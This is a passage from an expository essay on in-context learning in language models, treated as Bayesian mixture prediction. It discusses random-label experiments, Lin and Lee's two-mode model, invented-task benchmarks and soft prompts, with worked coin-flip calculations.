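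A predictor that starts with a uniform prior over all biases has an expected excess loss of only about 4 bits over the same 1,000 flips. The 0.7 coin is not one of the three coins in the mixture, but it belongs to the family of coins that the uniform prior covers.

### Where selecting ends and learning begins

A uniform prior over a coin's bias assigns zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.7, but the predictor's forecasts still converge to 0.7 as it sees more flips of a coin with that bias. We could say that the flips selected this coin from an infinite set or that they taught the predictor the coin's bias, and the calculation would be the same.

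The same is true of the two-level prior that Wakayama and Suzuki studied. Identifying the family of functions, which looks like selecting, and finding the function within it, which looks like learning, are both updates of a single posterior.

The distinction between known and new tasks is also unclear when a task combines familiar parts. Suppose each document combines one of 1,000 vocabularies with one of 1,000 sentence structures, chosen independently. A mixture over all million pairs needs at most about 20 bits to identify any pair, even one that never occurred in training. But a mixture over only the pairs in the training documents gives a missing pair no weight. If there are 100,000 documents, at least nine tenths of the pairs are missing. The training data fit both mixtures, so whether a missing pair counts as known or new depends on how the network generalises.

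### Giving the examples wrong labels

Researchers can test whether examples select a known task by giving them random labels. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. Random labels should do little harm if the examples only tell the model to judge sentiment, which it can already do, but they should make its answers much less accurate if the examples teach it which reviews count as positive.

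Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried this with six language models, which had 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 datasets. Most prompts had 16 examples. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Other changes often lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered several models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels from inputs in the usual way. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. GPT-J was more sensitive to wrong labels. It lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, though it still did better than with no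 examples.

These results fit the idea that a prompt selects a known task, but they don't show that the labels had no effect on the models, because random labels can greatly change a Bayesian mixture's forecasts without making it less accurate. For example, a mixture might combine a source that gives the right label 95 per cent of the time with another, given a prior weight of one in a thousand, that picks one of two labels at random. If 8 of the 16 labels are right, the random source becomes about 590 times more probable than the accurate one. The mixture's forecast for the right label falls from 0.95 to just over 0.50. The right label is still the more probable of the two, so the mixture's accuracy is unchanged, but its log loss is much higher.

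Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured log loss as well as accuracy. They tested models from the LLaMa and Falcon families with every number of examples that fit in the context, averaging over 500 random sets. With the longest prompts, random labels raised LLaMa-2-70B's log loss on all nine tasks, by 0.04 to 0.80 nats. Smaller models also usually did worse with random labels when they beat guessing with correct ones.

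Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the earlier study found so little effect from random labels. It didn't measure log loss, which is more sensitive to them, and only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights. Most of its prompts had 16 examples, and random labels do more harm in longer prompts. Some of its tasks may also have been too hard for the models even with correct labels.

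They also tested whether models could tell which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task the models couldn't have seen in training. LLaMa-2 models did significantly better than chance and improved with more examples. The models learned something new in the everyday sense, since they couldn't have learned from the web how these two people write to each other. But the web is full of conversations between people with different styles, so a good mixture would cover the general task of telling writers apart.

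### Preferences that examples do not override

The models had more trouble with labels that contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. Kossen and colleagues found that performance typically levelled off before the models fully adopted the new labelling. Extra instructions sometimes helped but never fully solved the problem.

A strong prior can't easily explain this levelling off. Suppose a mixture gives the hypothesis that all labels are reversed a prior weight of one in a million, and each example is 19 times more probable if the labels are reversed than if they aren't. Five examples multiply the odds of reversal by about 2.5 million, making it more likely than not. The levelling off suggests that the models gave the new labelling almost no weight or that they updated badly on such unusual prompts. Kossen and colleagues also found that the models relied more on examples near the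 end of the prompt. The models that Gupta and colleagues tested did the same with coin flips.

### A Bayesian model with two modes

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) describes selecting a known task and learning a new one as two effects of the same Bayesian update. In the paper's model, a prompt lists inputs x with outputs y = wx plus noise. The pretraining tasks form groups. Within each group, the slopes w follow a bell curve around a centre, and the inputs cluster around a typical value.

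Examples change the posterior in two ways. Re-weighting gives more weight to groups that fit the examples, which resembles selecting a known task. Shifting moves each group's centre towards the slope that fits the examples, which resembles learning. With one input variable, a group's centre moves from c to

(c + δΣxy) / (1 + δΣx²),

where the sums run over the examples and δ is the variance of slopes within a group divided by the variance of the output noise. The model's predicted slope is the average of the shifted centres, weighted by the groups' posterior weights.

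If δ is zero, each group contains a single slope and examples can only select among those slopes, as with the three coins. If δ is small but positive, re-weighting dominates at first, and shifting dominates after enough examples.

The theory also explains how more examples can increase the error at first. In one of Lin and Lee's settings, one group has slopes near −1 and inputs around +1, and the other has slopes near +1 and inputs around −1. The prompt has a slope of +1, which matches the second group, but its inputs cluster around +1, which matches the first. Each input provides an average of 2 nats of evidence for the wrong group. Because the model allows for noise in the outputs, each output provides only 1 nat for the right group. The wrong group therefore gains weight with each example, and the predicted slope moves towards −1.

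Shifting eventually corrects this. In this setting δ is 0.000625, so 32 typical examples move the wrong group's centre only from −1 to −0.92, and moving it to zero takes about 800. Lin and Lee calculated that selection dominated up to about 32 examples, after which the error began to fall.

GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, followed a similar pattern. Its accuracy was 76.2 per cent with no examples, 72.5 with one and 86.4 with several. Xie and colleagues attributed such dips to the prompt's unfamiliar format, whereas Lin and Lee suggest that a few examples can lead the model to retrieve the wrong skill. Lin and Lee showed GPT-3.5 one English question with its Korean translation, then a second English question asking what colour a banana is. The model replied in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question. We can't tell from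 the LAMBADA figures alone which explanation is right.

### Adding one to a sum

Lin and Lee also tested GPT-4 on an altered form of addition. In each example, a question mark replaced the operation, and the answer was one more than the sum of the two numbers. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the ordinary sum and how often it followed the altered rule.

| Examples | Ordinary sum (%) | Sum plus one (%) |
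|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 63.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 66.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 75.6 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 83.2 |

With no examples, GPT-4 sometimes replied that it needed to know the operation. With one or two, it mostly added normally, and by eight examples it usually followed the altered rule. This matches the predicted change from selecting a known task to learning a new one.

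The number of examples GPT-4 needs is harder to explain. If it were choosing between exact formulas, a single example such as 73 and 80 giving 154 would rule out ordinary addition. A Bayesian predictor that allowed for mistakes in the examples could reasonably still give ordinary addition some probability, but a consistent error of one should soon have made it unlikely. Lin and Lee's theory treats the outputs as noisy, so it can produce a curve of the right shape, but it doesn't predict how many examples GPT-4 needs.

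The theory also predicts that random labels eventually hurt performance, even when they help at first. Lin and Lee therefore repeated part of Min and colleagues' experiment with more than 32 examples, using GPT-4 and models from the Mistral and Llama 2 families. With random labels, the error rate fell and then rose as they added examples. It began rising much sooner than with correct labels, so longer prompts alone can't explain the increase.

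### Invented tasks and newer models

To rule out recall, researchers have to invent tasks. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes a test in which each prompt introduces a small artificial language. The examples show invented word stems with suffixes, and the question is about a stem and a combination that the examples leave out. A program builds each stem from 36 beginnings, 9 vowels and 22 endings, which gives 7,128 possible stems, and draws the suffixes from a list of 30. Because every prompt uses a fresh selection, a model can't succeed by memorising which stems go with which suffixes, or by copying whatever followed the same stem earlier.

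This design does not rule out selection. Many human languages build words from stems and suffixes, so a language model may already have learned this pattern. A model that solved the task would have learned new words and endings within a familiar kind of grammar.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open-weight models can form internal representations of meanings defined only in the prompt, but struggle to use them to predict the next token. They also had difficulty with a new task that required applying such meanings, and even the best closed reasoning models in the study couldn't do this task reliably. Looking only at a network's internal states could therefore overstate how well it learns in context.

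*CL-bench* (2026) uses more realistic material. Its 1,899 tasks are based on 500 contexts that contain knowledge the models need but shouldn't have from pretraining. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks. Several newer models have come out since, so this score doesn't show the limit of current models.

These results are evidence against the idea that today's models can learn anything a prompt explains. They are less informative about the mixture account, because a model could improve its forecasts considerably and still fail a task that requires many correct steps. A low score also doesn't show whether the task was missing from the mixture or the network approximated the mixture badly.

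### What a prompt can select

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) ask which tasks a prompt can prepare an ideal Bayesian predictor for. If the target is a single source in the mixture, a long typical sample from that source is usually enough.

Such a prompt may have to be very long. After n typical flips of a coin with a bias of 0.2, a predictor with a uniform prior has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.4/√n. Reducing this to 0.01 takes about 1,600 flips.

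A prompt generally can't prepare the predictor for a mixture of several sources, even if it knows each one. After h heads in n flips, the posterior under a uniform prior is proportional to

θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h),

which has only one peak, at h/n. A balanced prompt makes both sides equally likely on the next flip, but it does so by concentrating the posterior around 0.5. After 50 heads and 50 tails, one more head raises the forecast only to 0.505, while a predictor that knew the coin's bias was either 0.2 or 0.8 would go to 0.68.

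A prompt doesn't always narrow the posterior. If the prior contains only two coins, with biases of one third and two thirds, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves both equally likely. An unlikely prompt can even spread the posterior out. If a fair coin starts 1,024 times more probable than one that always lands tails, ten tails in a row make the two equally probable.

Genewein and colleagues also show that a prompt can make Solomonoff induction approximate any computable distribution, including a mixture of two coins. The prompt consists of longer and longer stretches, each sampled independently from the target distribution. In the coin example, each stretch would come from one of the two coins, picked at random. Solomonoff's mixture contains a source that follows this procedure, so the predictor can learn to expect another such stretch after seeing enough of them. Nobody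 knows whether a short prompt could do the same. A language model has been trained on descriptions of many random procedures, so the coin predictor's limit may not apply to it in the same form.

An ideal predictor can sometimes predict a source outside the mixture well, because a source in the mixture may make almost the same predictions. Genewein and colleagues call a task substantially novel only if it requires behaviour unlike that of any source in the mixture. An ideal predictor's loss on such a task stays high whatever the prompt.

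### Prompts that are not made of tokens

To test these limits, Genewein and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs on sequences of 100 flips from coins with random biases. They then looked for the best six-flip prompt for a coin with a bias of 0.2, but none of the 64 possible prompts was good enough. For example, one head and five tails give a forecast of 0.25, which keeps changing with each further flip.

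They also tried soft prompts, which replace tokens with lists of numbers that an optimisation algorithm adjusts. Soft prompts of six items were enough for both networks to predict the single coin optimally. But soft prompts failed on an equal mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, even with 25 items. Changing all the weights worked for both networks. Soft prompts aren't sequences of observations, so the theory doesn't strictly cover them, but their failure on the mixture is what the theory would suggest.

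Genewein and colleagues cite similar findings by Petrov and colleagues, who concluded that tuned prompts can bring out skills a model already has but may fail to teach it tasks that require new patterns of attention.

### Broad training data or a helpful architecture

Language models succeed on some tasks that seem absent from their training data. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* leaves open whether the training data are broad enough to cover these tasks or the network's own biases help it generalise beyond the mixture. The data could cover a task that seems new if it is an unfamiliar member of a known family. The mixture bound then explains the success if the family has a reasonable prior weight and the network approximates the mixture well on that family.

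Some evidence favours coverage. The transformers that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts failed on prompts from new concepts, and Raventós and colleagues found that transformers generalised to new regression tasks only when the training tasks were diverse enough. But Xie and colleagues also found that an LSTM and a transformer with almost the same loss on documents had very different accuracy on prompts. Coverage can't explain this difference, because both models had the same training data. Ujváry and colleagues' transformers also generalised to prompts that had zero probability under the training distribution.

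Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for networks with random, untrained weights. The transformer came close to the optimal predictor for coins of unknown bias, while the prompts had very little effect on the LSTM. After pretraining, the two architectures behaved much alike. The result suggests that a transformer contains useful computations before any training, but it doesn't show a transformer learning a new task from a few examples, because tuning each prompt took 256,000 sequences from the target task. The transformer's forecasts also quickly got worse past the length of the 50-flip sequences used for tuning.

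The two explanations also overlap. In the example with vocabularies and sentence structures, the documents don't determine whether a pair missing from them gets any weight. Broad data can make that pair familiar only if the network tends to learn vocabulary and structure separately, and this tendency must come from the architecture or the training algorithm.

One possible test is to remove a whole family of tasks from the training data, train several architectures to the same loss on the remaining data, and compare them on the removed tasks. Any differences would have to come from the networks or how they were trained. If the networks did equally well, the result would be ambiguous, because they might share a helpful bias or the remaining data might still cover the removed tasks indirectly. The second possibility is very hard to exclude for models trained on web text. Genewein and colleagues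 point out that a large language model's training distribution is known only implicitly, so it is hard to say what would be substantially new to the model.
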